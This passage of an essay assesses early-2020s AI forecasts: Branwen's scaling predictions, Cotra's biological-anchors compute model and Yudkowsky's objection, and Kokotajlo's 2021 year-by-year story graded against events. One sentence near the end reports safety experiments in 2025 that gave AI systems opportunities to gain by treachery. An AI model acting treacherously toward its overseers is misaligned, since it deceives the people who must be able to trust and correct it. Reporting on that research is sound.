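Branwen expected the largest vision models to stop being fooled by adversarial examples without any special defenses. These are images with changes too small for a person to notice that make a network misidentify them, for instance taking a panda for a gibbon. In a 2025 note, he wrote that this robustness has not been shown and that researchers have dropped the question, partly because they moved to smaller models. He also expected a large network that keeps training while in use to go on learning without losing what it had learned before. According to his note, research still strongly supports this, but nobody uses it in practice.

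Branwen rates as "largely true" his prediction that deep learning would take over the analysis of data in tables, where older statistical methods had lasted longest. He adds that specialists in one of those methods still deny that this has happened.

One of his best predictions has no note. He wrote that Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, would be the largest dense transformer, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token. DeepMind's Chinchilla study had just found that developers were making models too big for the amount of data they used. At the end of 2025, no company had announced a larger dense model. Though a leading advocate of scaling, he correctly predicted that its most visible form would stop, revising his own 2020 advice to head for trillions of parameters. His prediction that self-driving cars would make no major progress over the next two years, which also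 has no note, has aged worse.

Two other passages are closer to what happened after 2022 than anything in the original essay. Branwen suggested that automated theorem proving might be about to improve suddenly, and the Olympiad results of 2024 and 2025 fit that suggestion well. He also expected much more from "inner monologue", having a model write out its intermediate steps, and from training a model on the best of its own answers. Neither idea requires a larger network, so by 2022 he was counting on broad scaling.

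### Could anything have refuted it?

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, two philosophers, argue that the most interesting form of the scaling hypothesis can't be tested. They use "weak" and "strong" differently from Branwen. Their weak version claims only that a model's error falls along a particular kind of smooth curve as computing power grows. It would be easy to refute if the curve flattened, but few people would care about the curve if it had nothing to do with abilities. Their strong version claims that new abilities appear unexpectedly as the error falls. They argue that no result can contradict this version because it doesn't predict which abilities will appear or when, so a believer can respond to a large model's failure by saying that the next one will succeed.

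They add that some abilities may seem to appear suddenly because of how researchers score answers. A model that gets each digit of a five-digit answer right 50 percent of the time will get the whole answer right only about 3 percent of the time. At 80 percent per digit, it gets 33 percent of the answers right, and at 95 percent it gets 77 percent. If researchers count only perfect answers, steady improvement looks like a sudden leap. In one of the studies they cite, apparent leaps in arithmetic by GPT models disappeared once researchers gave partial credit. The same could be true of some of the jumps that impressed Branwen, though a user who needs the correct sum will still find the later model far more useful.

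They also doubt that tests designed for people measure the same thing in machines. People who do well on one part of an IQ test tend to do well on the others, which is why psychologists think the test measures something general. Language models don't show the same pattern, so an IQ score for a chatbot may mean very little. This is also a reason to be cautious about the WinoGrande result.

Their objection is too sweeping as a description of Branwen's essay. He predicted that models would solve the WinoGrande test by the time they reached ten trillion parameters, which could have turned out to be wrong. He also listed ways the approach might have failed, such as running out of text or reaching a size at which networks stopped improving. If a model with 100 times GPT-3's computing power had been no better at anything people cared about, he would have had a hard time defending the hypothesis.

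But the objection does apply to the most important part of the essay. Branwen could not say what abilities larger models would gain, and he admitted it. He described the theoretical case for pretraining as "an argument admitting neither confutation nor conviction", which is close to what the philosophers said four years later. A reader in 2020 could have learned from his essay that bigger models were worth building, but not that five years later they would win mathematics medals and still make up facts.

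Branwen challenged anyone who was still sure that AGI was not coming to say "what specific task, what specific number" would change their mind, but his own essay has only one good answer to that question, the estimate for WinoGrande.

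## Ajeya Cotra: a forecast from computing power, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection

Branwen couldn't say how large a network would have to be to do any particular job. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy estimated how much computing power it would take to train a transformative AI, and when someone would be able to afford that much. She used brains and evolution as reference points, so people call her report "Bio Anchors".

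When Cotra (2020) posted *Draft report on AI timelines* on the forum LessWrong in September 2020, she asked readers not to share its key graphs on social media because the draft might well contain errors. According to Alexander, writing in Astral Codex Ten in February 2026, it still became the landmark AI forecast of the early 2020s.

### Six guesses at the size of the job

Cotra began by asking how many operations it would take to train a transformative AI using only the ideas available in 2020. Nobody had trained one, so she looked to natural processes that had produced intelligence and estimated how much computation each would correspond to. She called these estimates anchors and weighted each by how likely she thought it was to be the right guide.

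| Anchor | Idea behind it | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | what a human brain computes while growing up, raised because machines learn less efficiently | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | a brain-sized network that gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | the same, with feedback after hours or days | 10³⁴ | 30% |
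| Neural network, long horizon | the same, with feedback after months or years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Genome | a network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | everything animal nervous systems have computed since they first appeared | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

CeSIA, a French AI safety center, lists these medians for the lifetime and neural-network anchors. The weights add up to 90 percent because, as Epoch AI explains, Cotra kept the other 10 percent for the possibility that every anchor is far too low. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations, so even the lowest anchor is about 30,000 times larger.

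The evolution anchor sounds the strangest. Cotra counted only nematodes, tiny worms so numerous that she could treat all other animals as a rounding error. Together they perform perhaps 10²⁵ operations per second, and they have had roughly 10¹⁶ seconds to do it, which gives 10⁴¹. (Alexander's 2026 essay has 10⁴⁵.)

She put most weight on the neural-network anchors, which Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, builds up in steps. She took the human brain to perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and guessed that a machine would need ten times as many because the designs of 2020 were less refined. Existing networks have a fairly stable ratio of operations to parameters, and from this she estimated that such a machine would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. That is slightly fewer than the brain has synapses, and about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3 has. Training compute is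 then a product of three numbers:

training compute = F × H × D

F is the number of operations the network performs per second. D is the number of lessons it needs. This number grows with the number of parameters, and Cotra estimated it from scaling laws. H is the "effective horizon", roughly how many seconds the network must run before it learns whether it did well. Someone learning to type sees each mistake at once, while someone learning to run a company may wait years to find out whether a decision was good.

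The estimate depends heavily on H. With a one-second horizon, Cotra's median is about 10³¹ operations. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so a one-year horizon raises the requirement to more than 10³⁸. She called H her biggest source of uncertainty and thought that anything from one second to several years was plausible, so the most detailed part of the model depended on a quantity that could be off by a factor of ten million.

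### What she thought short training could do

Cotra took a broad view of scaling. She thought that networks trained with short horizons, using techniques much like those of 2020, could automate or greatly speed up more than 5 percent of paid work. For example, she described how a company might build a customer-service agent by training a language model on text from the internet, then on transcripts of real calls. Once the agent was in use, the company would train it further by reinforcement learning, guided by people's ratings of its answers.

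OpenAI built InstructGPT in much the same way. Researchers had published the idea of learning from human preferences in 2017, but Cotra saw how it would combine with a model like GPT-3. She also suggested training models to program by rewarding them when their code ran without errors and passed tests, as developers later did. She offered these as illustrations of what short training could achieve and gave no dates for them. They still count in her favor on the mechanism check, because she expected useful AI to need these further stages as well as a larger network.

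### From a requirement to a date

Cotra then compared the requirement with what people could afford in each later year. She projected that cheaper computation and growing budgets would make larger training runs possible, while better algorithms would lower the requirement. Her probability of transformative AI by a given year is the total weight she gave to requirements that people could afford to meet by then.

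The medium-horizon anchor is about 3 × 10¹⁰ times GPT-3's training compute. If price, spending and algorithms together bring a 3.6-fold improvement each year, reaching it takes about 19 years, which gives 2039. Cotra's median of 2052 was later mainly because she did not expect spending to keep rising so fast, since spending on a training run can outgrow the economy for only so long. She also put 35 percent of the weight on the long-horizon and evolution anchors and on no anchor (10 percent of the total), and these add little probability before the middle of the century. Later writers often round her median, and *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) gives it as 2050.

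She thought most algorithmic progress was a steady accumulation of small improvements. She treated breakthroughs separately, as the chance that a new idea would bring the difficulty of training a transformative model "down from 'astronomically large' / 'impossible' to 'broadly feasible.'" Her forecast relied heavily on scaling and, with 90 percent of the weight on the anchors, did not need such an idea. She assumed that the methods of 2020 would probably work if somebody could pay for a large enough training run, and that ordinary research would steadily reduce the bill.

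In a long comment under *Draft report on AI timelines*, one reader called the framework the best thing written on the subject and compared it to a climate model. Someone who thought data was the real bottleneck, for example, could enter a different trend and still use the framework. This flexibility is a strength, but it also means that two people can enter different numbers and get dates decades apart.

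### Expected and actual growth

Some of those inputs can be compared with what happened. The comparison uses effective compute, which is a product of four factors:

effective compute = spending × operations per dollar × training length × algorithmic efficiency

The first three determine the physical computing power used in a training run: how many chips a company can buy, how much work each dollar's worth does, and how long the company keeps them on one model. Epoch AI calls algorithmic efficiency the "compute efficiency gain". If a new technique lets developers reach the same ability with a tenth of the computation, the gain is ten, and a training run that uses it has ten times the effective compute of an otherwise identical run.

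In 2023 Tom Davidson published an extended version of Cotra's model in which AI speeds up its own development, and the median moved from 2053 to 2043. Two years later John Crox compared the growth that Davidson had assumed with Epoch AI's measurements. Alexander, who applies the comparison to Cotra as well, gives these yearly rates (the expected physical rate is simply 3.6 divided by 1.3):

| | Expected | Found |
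|---|---|---|
| Physical computing power | about 2.8× | 3.6× |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Effective compute, per year | 3.6× | 10.7× |
| Effective compute, over five years | about 600× | about 140,000× |

The figure 3.6 is both the expected growth of effective compute and the observed growth of physical compute alone. Confusing the two would make Cotra seem exactly right.

The difference between the yearly rates became large as it compounded. At the expected rate, a 140,000-fold increase would have taken more than nine years, but it took five. The forecast was too low by a factor of about 230, which comes from a factor of about 65 for algorithms multiplied by only about 3.5 for physical computing power. Cotra was close on spending and on the price of computation, which is impressive because most people in 2020 would have found a forecast of giant data centers extravagant.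 She did not account for the growing length of training runs.

The size of the miss is less certain than the table suggests. Crox's own summary puts growth in effective compute at about 12-fold a year, against 2.5-fold in Davidson's interactive model. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) cites an Epoch trend of 4.5-fold a year for physical computing power, well above 3.6-fold. Algorithmic progress is harder to measure, and one later estimate, in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), is 16-fold to 60-fold a year. All of these figures make the forecast look even slower.

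Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 for AGI once Crox puts in Epoch's numbers, but Crox also changed another input. The faster growth rates alone moved the model's date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. To get to about 2030, Crox also cut the effective compute that full automation would require from 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³², on the grounds that the systems of 2024 could already do a little of the work of AI research. This second change is a judgment about how close AI has come, and nobody can check it as one can check a budget. Correcting the growth rates therefore explains only part of the difference between Cotra's date and the dates that later became popular.

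### One study of image recognition

Cotra's estimate for algorithms came mainly from one paper, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They took six image-recognition networks published between 2012 and 2019 and trained each until it matched AlexNet's 2012 result on the ImageNet test. The best network of 2019 needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet, which means the computation required had halved about every 16 months.

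Cotra also looked at commercial programs for solving a standard set of scheduling and planning problems, whose running time had halved about every 13 months over 21 years. An older survey of six fields suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months. But she thought all these rates might be too optimistic for transformative AI. Researchers could work directly on getting a better ImageNet result with less computation, whereas nobody could run a transformative model to see whether it needed less. Such a model might also need progress on several problems at once, such as vision, language and motor control. So she lowered the rate to about 30 percent a year, or one halving every 32 months.

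Her caution made the error worse but didn't cause most of it. Over five years, Hernandez and Brown's ImageNet rate gives a 13-fold improvement, Cotra's rate gives a bit less than fourfold, and the threefold yearly gain that Epoch found gives about 240-fold. If she had used the ImageNet rate unchanged, her estimate would still have been too low by a factor of 18.

Alexander's explanation is that they had measured an easy task. The apparent speed of algorithmic progress can differ by a factor of ten depending on the task. By 2019, researchers had already found most of the easy ways to match a network from 2012, but language models still had a lot of room to improve. If that is right, Cotra's downward adjustment was in the wrong direction. She reasoned that progress would be slower on a hard, general task than on a narrow one with a clear score, but it seems to have been faster.

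Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on the model's other three main components, and that she expected many people to want to change her numbers. The blogger Nostalgebraist thought this admission was honest but damning, because she had spent her time on the wrong things. His main complaint was that the model depended on computers continuing to get cheaper, which turned out not to matter much. The forecast failed on algorithmic progress, which he mentioned almost as an aside.

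Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the AI safety organization Apollo Research, found a related fault in 2022. Cotra used single values instead of ranges for the rates at which prices fell and algorithms improved. Her model therefore took no account of her doubts about those rates, and it does worse on the confidence check than her written text. If she had entered a range of, for example, 20 to 200 percent a year for algorithms, the model would have shown a much larger chance of early arrival. She gave only a 10 percent chance of arrival by 2031.

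### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky attacked the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, published in December 2021. He objected first to the anchors. The brain runs on about 20 watts, he pointed out, but nobody would conclude that AGI will arrive when engineers learn to supply a computer with 20 watts. A machine that thinks will use power differently from a brain, and Yudkowsky argued that it will use computation differently too. The amount of either that the brain needs is therefore almost no help in estimating how much the machine will need.

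This objection applies to Cotra's estimate of the network's size, which she based on the brain. It doesn't refute a calculation based on scaling laws, since those come from experiments on machines, but she used them only to estimate how much data a network of a given size would need.

The second objection was that new ideas can replace the method on which a forecast is based. AI had already moved from hand-written logical rules to search programs such as the chess computer Deep Blue, and then to deep learning. Even a careful extrapolation of the cost of AI under one of the earlier approaches would have had no bearing on the later ones. Cotra's steady rate of improvement accounts for better versions of a method but not for its replacement. Alexander reviewed the exchange in *Biological Anchors* in 2022 and found these two arguments the most persuasive, though he noted that they mostly make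 the forecast more uncertain without moving it in either direction.

Yudkowsky wanted to move the forecast earlier. He argued that a discovery can make AI cheaper to build but not more expensive, because researchers can always keep using the old method. And if the old method wouldn't work until the 2050s, many clever people would have thirty years and a strong incentive to find another.

Holden Karnofsky, one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, answered within the month in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He thought most of the critique targeted assumptions that Cotra's report explicitly did not make about how transformative AI would be built. On this reading, the anchors roughly estimate when computing power will be plentiful, and someone can accept them while expecting AI to be developed quite differently. That is fair to Cotra, who labeled her hypotheses as hypotheses. But it also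 weakens the case for her median of 2052, because if the route may be entirely different, readers need some other reason to believe that date.

### An argument with two branches

Yudkowsky's case for an earlier date makes most sense as an either-or argument, which is how Alexander interprets it in Astral Codex Ten. Either deep learning produces transformative AI sooner than Cotra thinks, or somebody finds a better method before it does. Both lead to a date before the 2050s.

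Cotra's forecast gives scaling a 50 percent chance of producing transformative AI by about 2050. If researchers also have an independent 40 percent chance of finding a much better method by then, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − (0.5 × 0.6), or 70 percent. Any chance of a second route raises the total, though some of the increase may be double counting, because Cotra had already included a trend for better algorithms and a separate allowance for breakthroughs.

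Yudkowsky's conclusion needed only one half of his disjunction to be true, and by Alexander's account the half he cared about failed while the other held. No new paradigm had replaced deep learning by early 2026. Deep learning had improved much faster than Cotra's numbers allowed, so people expected advanced AI earlier. Yudkowsky was right about the direction of Cotra's error, but he gets little credit on the mechanism check because his essay mostly argued for expecting a replacement.

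Yudkowsky deserves some credit, though, because he had warned that what researchers know is much harder to forecast than hardware. Cotra got the hardware and the spending nearly right and went badly wrong on the term for researchers' knowledge. But he had in mind an idea that changes everything at once, and most of what Epoch measured was a fast accumulation of smaller ones, so her error doesn't look like the kind he described.

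### The argument reopens in 2026

Alexander thinks Cotra's premises were impressively correct but her conclusion was about twenty years too late, mostly because of one badly estimated number. Progress since 2020 did come from larger amounts of computing power, and effective compute was a workable way to measure it. Cotra herself had moved her median to 2040 by 2022. There was no transformative AI when Alexander wrote, so he was comparing her forecast with newer ones, which he placed between the late 2020s and the 2040s. If those are wrong, her original forecast of 2052 could still turn out to be a good guess.

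He is also not very worried about the odder anchors. He says the highest and lowest roughly cancel, and that the model gives almost the same dates if one keeps only the anchor for a human-sized brain with a horizon of hours to days. An error of roughly a factor of ten in the horizon hardly matters when there are twelve orders of magnitude to cross.

The reply is that Yudkowsky objected to the method, and an average doesn't answer that objection. Breaking an unknown quantity into parts works well when each part is roughly right. If five estimates are multiplied and each is off by a factor of two in a random direction, the product will typically be off by less than a factor of five. But if one of the five has no connection with the real quantity, the other four can't correct the error, and neither can averaging the result with several others of the same kind. On this view, the nematodes should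 have been a warning. The number of operations that worms have performed since they evolved has no obvious connection with what it takes to train a machine, and a method that uses such a number may also use others that only look more plausible. Two bad anchors cancel out only by luck, which isn't evidence for the one in the middle.

The other dispute is about whether the new idea arrived. In 2024 developers began to get large gains from reasoning models, which spend more computation on working out an answer. Epoch AI found that these models brought a one-time jump in ability and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Nobody would have expected this from training compute alone. GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, while earlier numbered GPT models had each used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Yudkowsky's supporters can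 reasonably say that this was the kind of development he had warned about. Alexander mentions the change but considers it too small to be a paradigm shift or to explain much of an error as large as Cotra's. The extra computation also costs money every time the model answers a question, so it can't grow forever without making the model more expensive than a person.

Cotra's forecast needed estimates of how fast effective compute would grow and how much would be enough. The rejoinder is strongest against the growth estimate. That estimate was wrong, but measurement could correct it, and the correction improved the model. Alexander's evidence for the estimate of how much compute would be enough is much weaker. He says that the anchors fit with how far AI has come and with how far it subjectively feels as if it still has to go, but the second of these is an impression.

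Only the lifetime anchor has come close to being tested. If effective compute grew 140,000-fold from GPT-3's starting point, the largest models of 2025 had the equivalent of about 4 × 10²⁸ operations. That is past the anchor's median, and transformative AI had not arrived, which fits with the low weight of 5 percent that Cotra gave this anchor. The next anchor is more than two thousand times higher than the 2025 level. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, the largest models would reach it in a little over three years. Until then, there is no evidence from training runs of that size for or against the anchors that have most of the weight in her forecast.

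## Daniel Kokotajlo: a year-by-year story from 2022 to 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo used several of Cotra's numbers in a story with a passage for each year from 2022 to 2026. He posted the story, *What 2026 looks like*, on LessWrong on 6 August 2021, almost sixteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Kokotajlo wrote the story for a workshop on vignettes, concrete accounts of how the future might go. Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, had asked for someone to describe the world in every year up to an "insane intelligence explosion", because he couldn't write a plausible version unless everything happened ridiculously fast. Kokotajlo found it hard too. He kept asking himself what would really happen next, and in many places he left in something that seemed implausible because he couldn't think of anything more likely.

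Each year in the story builds on the one before, so the story is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If each year had a 50 percent chance of going as written once the earlier years had, all five together would have about a 3 percent chance. An early mistake can also undermine later predictions. The assistants in Kokotajlo's 2026 depend on an invention he placed in 2025, so if that invention never came, they would have to be developed another way.

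### From bigger models to models that run longer

In the story, OpenAI, Google, Facebook and DeepMind all have multimodal transformers by 2022, about the size of GPT-3 but trained on images and video as well as text. The companies train them further for jobs such as answering questions or chatting. By 2023 the biggest have half a trillion parameters, about three times as many as GPT-3. Training one takes a year, costs hundreds of millions of dollars and uses a significant share of the chips Nvidia makes.

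In 2024 growth in model size stalls. Companies spend their money on adapting existing models, and the largest training run stays at about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly 160 times GPT-3's.

Progress now comes from what Kokotajlo called "bureaucracies", programs that divide a job among several uses of a language model. If someone tells an assistant to buy a USB stick, for example, one part of the program passes the request to a "smart buyer" part, which searches the web, compares prices and reviews, and places the order. In 2022 these programs are mostly written instructions to a language model, and they aren't very useful. By 2025 developers have replaced many of the instructions with trained networks and use reinforcement learning to improve the whole program at once. "Making models bigger is not what's cool anymore," Kokotajlo wrote of that year. Researchers would rather make them run longer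 before they answer.

Kokotajlo's story is an example of broad scaling because deep learning remains the core method throughout. But he expected strict scaling to lose its leading role within about three years, which was an unusual prediction for a scaling writer in 2021. Branwen didn't predict anything similar until May 2022.

Kokotajlo still thought size mattered. His 2026 assistants needed "bigger and more advanced models" as well as better training. He left open whether scaling would fix self-driving cars. In his 2023, most people think the cars have failed because current methods can't handle the complexity of the real world. A few "true believers" think the same networks would work if they were a hundred times bigger, or could crash a hundred thousand times while learning, but nobody can afford to test this.

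### The technical claims against events

Jonny Spicer graded the passages for 2022 to 2024 in February 2025, and Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through the whole story with Kokotajlo for the magazine Asterisk. These are the main technical claims:

| Year | Kokotajlo's claim in 2021 | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | four companies have giant models that also handle images and video | late in the year, the best model on public sale was still a text-only variant of GPT-3 | too early |
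| 2022 | companies turn language models into chatbots that are fun but erratic | OpenAI released ChatGPT in November | right |
| 2023 | the biggest models have half a trillion parameters and cost hundreds of millions of dollars | training costs passed $100 million; OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size | about right on cost, size unknown |
| 2024 | the largest training run uses about 5 × 10²⁵ operations | Epoch AI's central estimate in June was the same | right at mid-year |
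| 2024 | models that write notes to themselves get distracted and disappoint | reasoning models began to bring large gains late in the year | wrong by December |
| 2025 | researchers focus on running models longer | reasoning models and agents did run much longer | right |
| 2025 | AI plays the board game Diplomacy as well as human experts | Meta's program Cicero played at a high human level in 2022 | three years too late |
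| 2026 | assistants do serious economic work | programming assistants were doing so in 2026 | right, on 2026 evidence |

Kokotajlo later admitted that he had expected the public models of December 2022 to be somewhat better than they were. His figure for the largest training run was much more accurate. The exact match in June 2024 was partly luck, since outsiders have to estimate what companies don't publish, but a forecast made three years ahead could easily have been off by a factor of ten.

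The predicted stall in model size is harder to score. Spicer (2025), in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, put "We don't see anything substantially bigger" among the story's three most impressive predictions. A year later, Collier listed the same sentence among the things that did not happen, because companies had trained some bigger models in 2024 even as they paid more attention to efficiency. Kokotajlo agreed with her. Part of the disagreement may be that Spicer counted models the public could use in 2024, while Collier counted models companies were training.

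The story's numbers are not quite consistent either. The biggest models have half a trillion parameters in 2023 and nothing substantially bigger appears in 2024, yet in 2025 they are "trillions of parameters big already". They would have had to grow at least fourfold just as researchers lost interest in size. Kokotajlo told Collier that he got the trillions by extrapolating the recent growth of models. He seems to have applied that trend to 2025 even though it had already stopped in his story.

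Kokotajlo used Cotra's estimates for falling costs but expected prices and algorithms to improve about 50 percent faster than she did. In his story's 2025, better methods have cut the computation needed to train a giant model by a factor of ten, and computation costs a tenth as much, so a model that would have cost $1 billion in 2020 costs $10 million. At the rate Epoch AI measured, better algorithms alone would have brought a gain of about 240-fold over the same period. Kokotajlo had adjusted Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress, her least accurate number, in the right direction but by far too little. The error did less damage to his story than to her model, because he didn't use that number to calculate when each new ability would arrive.

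His worst technical miss was about chips. In the story, the shortage eases in 2024 because companies have had time to build many new factories. Spicer counted seven new factories between 2022 and 2024, of which only three seemed able to make chips relevant to AI, and none could make the most advanced ones. Collier added that the shortage got worse, especially for the fast memory that AI chips need, and suggested that people who expect rapid progress in AI tend to underestimate how long physical things take. Kokotajlo called this a myth. He pointed out that he had correctly predicted that self-driving cars would not arrive early, and that he had expected hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users in 2026 when, by his account, there were already billions. User numbers are weak evidence about how fast factories can be built, but one bad forecast about factories is also weak evidence of a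 general tendency.

### Spicer's grades

Spicer listed everything in the story's first three years that he could reasonably treat as a prediction. He gave each prediction 2 points if it was clearly right, 1 if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 if it was clearly wrong. He also rated its difficulty from 1, for something people generally knew already, to 5, for something with no trend to base a prediction on.

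| Grade | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | All three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
| Partly right or ambiguous | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| All claims | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

The last column sums the yearly figures. Spicer's own totals are 19 right, 8 partly right and 6 wrong, which add up to only 33. He says he found 33 predictions himself and a language model found two he had missed, so he may have updated the yearly figures but not his totals.

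Kokotajlo was clearly wrong on 7 of 35 dated claims, or 20 percent. Counting partly right claims as misses raises the share to 46 percent. Clear misses rose from about one in ten in the first two years to almost one in three in 2024. A rise is expected when each year of the story builds on the last, but the 2024 passage also covers society much more, and Spicer's impression was that Kokotajlo did better on specific technical claims. The long passages on propaganda, censorship and a politically divided internet were the weakest part of the story, and Kokotajlo told Collier that he had basically missed on those topics.

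The grades are rough. Spicer spent about an hour on them and relied mostly on intuition, with a quick web search when he was especially unsure. He changed several after hearing from the forecaster Eli Lifland, who hadn't checked them all and would soon publish a new scenario with Kokotajlo. For the largest training run of 2024, Spicer first cited a DeepSeek model that used less than a tenth of the predicted computation. He switched to Grok-2, which used about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, after a reader pointed it out.

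The choice of what to count as a prediction also matters. "The hype is building" counts as one prediction, and so does the cost of a training run. Three predictions impressed Spicer most. The first two, that no much bigger models would appear in 2024 and that the largest training run would use about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, are nearly the same. The third was that revenue would be high enough to cover training costs within a year or so. That was a good prediction, since OpenAI's annual revenue rate had passed $2 billion by the end of 2023, but it leaves out the cost of running the models for customers.

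No one graded a second forecaster from 2021 in the same way either. Spicer mentions that the research group Arb gave Isaac Asimov an average of 0.82 for correctness, compared with the 1.43 he gave Kokotajlo (the counts in the table give 1.34). But Asimov was looking 36 years ahead on average, and Spicer calls the comparison somewhat unfair. Spicer also had OpenAI's o3-mini grade some of the claims, and its correctness scores differed from his by an average of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 2. The model couldn't search the web, so this doesn't show that Spicer was wrong, but his grades still lack a proper second opinion.

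In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander wrote of Kokotajlo's story, "He got it all right." He immediately took back the "all", noting for example that the United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not in 2024 as the story had predicted. Alexander had also helped write AI 2027, the new scenario he was introducing. Nineteen clear hits out of 35 predictions is a very good result for a story this detailed, but a reader who trusted every sentence would have been misled fairly often.

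No comparable grading exists for 2025, but Collier and Kokotajlo discussed some of the smaller claims about that year. Kokotajlo had expected safety researchers to set up situations in which an AI could gain by treachery, and to get confusing results that people could use to support almost any conclusion. Collier says this happened a lot in 2025. Kokotajlo had also expected that a popular LessWrong post would turn out to be mostly written by an AI, but neither could remember such a case.

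### Notes to self

The mechanism check depends mostly on the passages for 2024 and 2025, where Kokotajlo explained how chatbots would become agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps. A language model runs its whole network once for each token it writes. Kokotajlo compared each run to a snap judgment, and suggested that a series of them might add up to something like thinking if the model writes notes that its later runs can read.

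In Kokotajlo's story, this works much less well in 2024 than people had hoped, even after further training. The model gets distracted, follows some silly idea and ends up writing gibberish. That fairly describes many attempts to build agents in 2023 and early 2024. But by the end of 2024, developers had used reinforcement learning to train models to write out long, useful reasoning before answering.

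Kokotajlo told Collier that his notes to self were basically "chain of thought", the usual name for this written working. He also said he had predicted all the transitions, from text predictors to text generators, then to chain of thought and then to agents, and roughly when each would happen. He deserves credit for describing the technique in 2021 and for expecting models to run longer in 2025. But he underestimated how far notes alone would go. In his story, longer thinking improves results only in 2025, inside the bureaucracies, while in reality a single model made large gains from it in 2024.

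His prediction about bureaucracies is harder to judge. He told Collier that the idea was the same as the agent frameworks of recent years, in which one model calls another and a third reviews the work. Grok 4 Heavy, which uses several agents, fits this well, while Claude Code fits less well because it runs a simple loop of tool requests. Kokotajlo had imagined experts inventing increasingly clever arrangements of models and keeping the ones that worked, but in 2025 a fairly plain arrangement could do a lot if the model was good enough.

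In the same interview, he listed very large bureaucracies (many agents working together) and online learning (a system that keeps learning while people use it) among the steps that still lay ahead in his newer scenario. In his story's 2025 passage, researchers were already working out how to make bureaucracies better at online learning.

### Diplomacy and the road to agents

Diplomacy is a board game about conquering Europe. The players negotiate in private and then all reveal their moves at once, so winning requires persuading others and guessing who will break their promises. A program needs both language and planning to play it well, which made the game a natural place for Kokotajlo to combine the chatbot with the game-playing programs of the 2010s.

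In his story, developers put a large pretrained transformer inside a bureaucracy and train the system by reinforcement learning on Diplomacy. A system that practices only against copies of itself may learn tricks that fail against people, so they build a website where a million people play against it. The following year they train bigger models on more and more games. This produces a companion that can play a video game with its owner and talk about it intelligently. The same technology finally makes assistants useful for paid work.

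Meta's Cicero reached a high level at Diplomacy in 2022, three years earlier than in Kokotajlo's story, but it was a smaller achievement than the one he had described and did little to bring general agents closer. Its developers had combined many small models in a way designed for that one game. Kokotajlo recalls that they kept it anonymous because people who knew they were playing an AI might have talked it into giving up its resources. He has said that Diplomacy "happened faster than I expected", though in a way that was harder to apply to other tasks.

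Kokotajlo told Collier that his story about games "was totally wrong", and that companies had instead trained agents in environments built from problems in mathematics, coding and web research. He says games didn't make business sense. Most video games are visual and many run in real time, so a model has to process an enormous number of image tokens, and a ChatGPT that could play Minecraft wouldn't bring OpenAI much more revenue. He thinks he should have done some rough arithmetic on this. He had already said in 2025, in reply to Spicer's grading, that he would put less emphasis on video games.

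This explains why companies did not train their assistants on Minecraft, but not why they passed over Diplomacy, which is mostly text. A more general reason is probably that companies could train models directly on the work they wanted done. A company that wants a programming assistant can have a model write programs and run tests on them, instead of hoping that skill at Diplomacy will carry over to software. Cotra had suggested almost exactly this in 2020, when she proposed rewarding models for code that passed its tests. Kokotajlo took his cost estimates from her report, but his idea of training on games was worse than her proposal.

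Kokotajlo was wrong about games but right about much of the mechanism. He expected companies to take a pretrained language model, give it tasks with a clear score, and use reinforcement learning to turn it into an agent. They did, but the tasks that worked were code and mathematics. His mistake matters for anyone who wanted to know in 2021 which skills would come first, because training on games would suggest good companions and negotiators, while the actual training produced good programmers and Olympiad contestants. It matters less for the larger question of whether agents could come from existing deep learning.

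### A rival list from the comments

Kokotajlo had challenged his critics to show him a more accurate story that they had written in 2021. One reader had already attempted something similar in a comment under the post, listing possibilities for each year from 2022 to 2026. The reader spent half an hour on the list and asked people not to take any of the possibilities too seriously.

| Year | The commenter's possibility | What happened |
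|---|---|---|
| 2022 | research models use browsers and other software | they did |
| 2023 | models can pass the multiple-choice part of the American bar exam | GPT-4 did |
| 2023 | dense models with about 10 trillion parameters match people on one language test | no company had announced a dense model that large by the end of 2025 |
| 2024 | the best models solve only about 40 percent of MATH, a set of competition problems | Google's Minerva had passed 50 percent in 2022 |
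| 2025 | self-driving still doesn't work everywhere in the United States | it didn't |

The commenter predicted some of the mechanism better than Kokotajlo did. In the commenter's list, language models use ordinary software from the start, and developers generate mathematics and code to train on when they run short of text from the web. Both predictions were much closer to how agents developed than Diplomacy was. But the commenter relied on far larger models and expected too little from them in mathematics. Kokotajlo correctly replied that model size probably wouldn't grow that fast.

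The comparison is not quite the one he asked for, because a list can include a good idea without explaining how it leads to the next one, whereas Kokotajlo had to describe a particular route from chatbots to assistants. Still, it suggests that people who followed the field closely were already discussing much of what now looks prophetic. Kokotajlo remembers that acquaintances at OpenAI and Anthropic read his story in 2021 and thought it seemed about right.

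### The missing year

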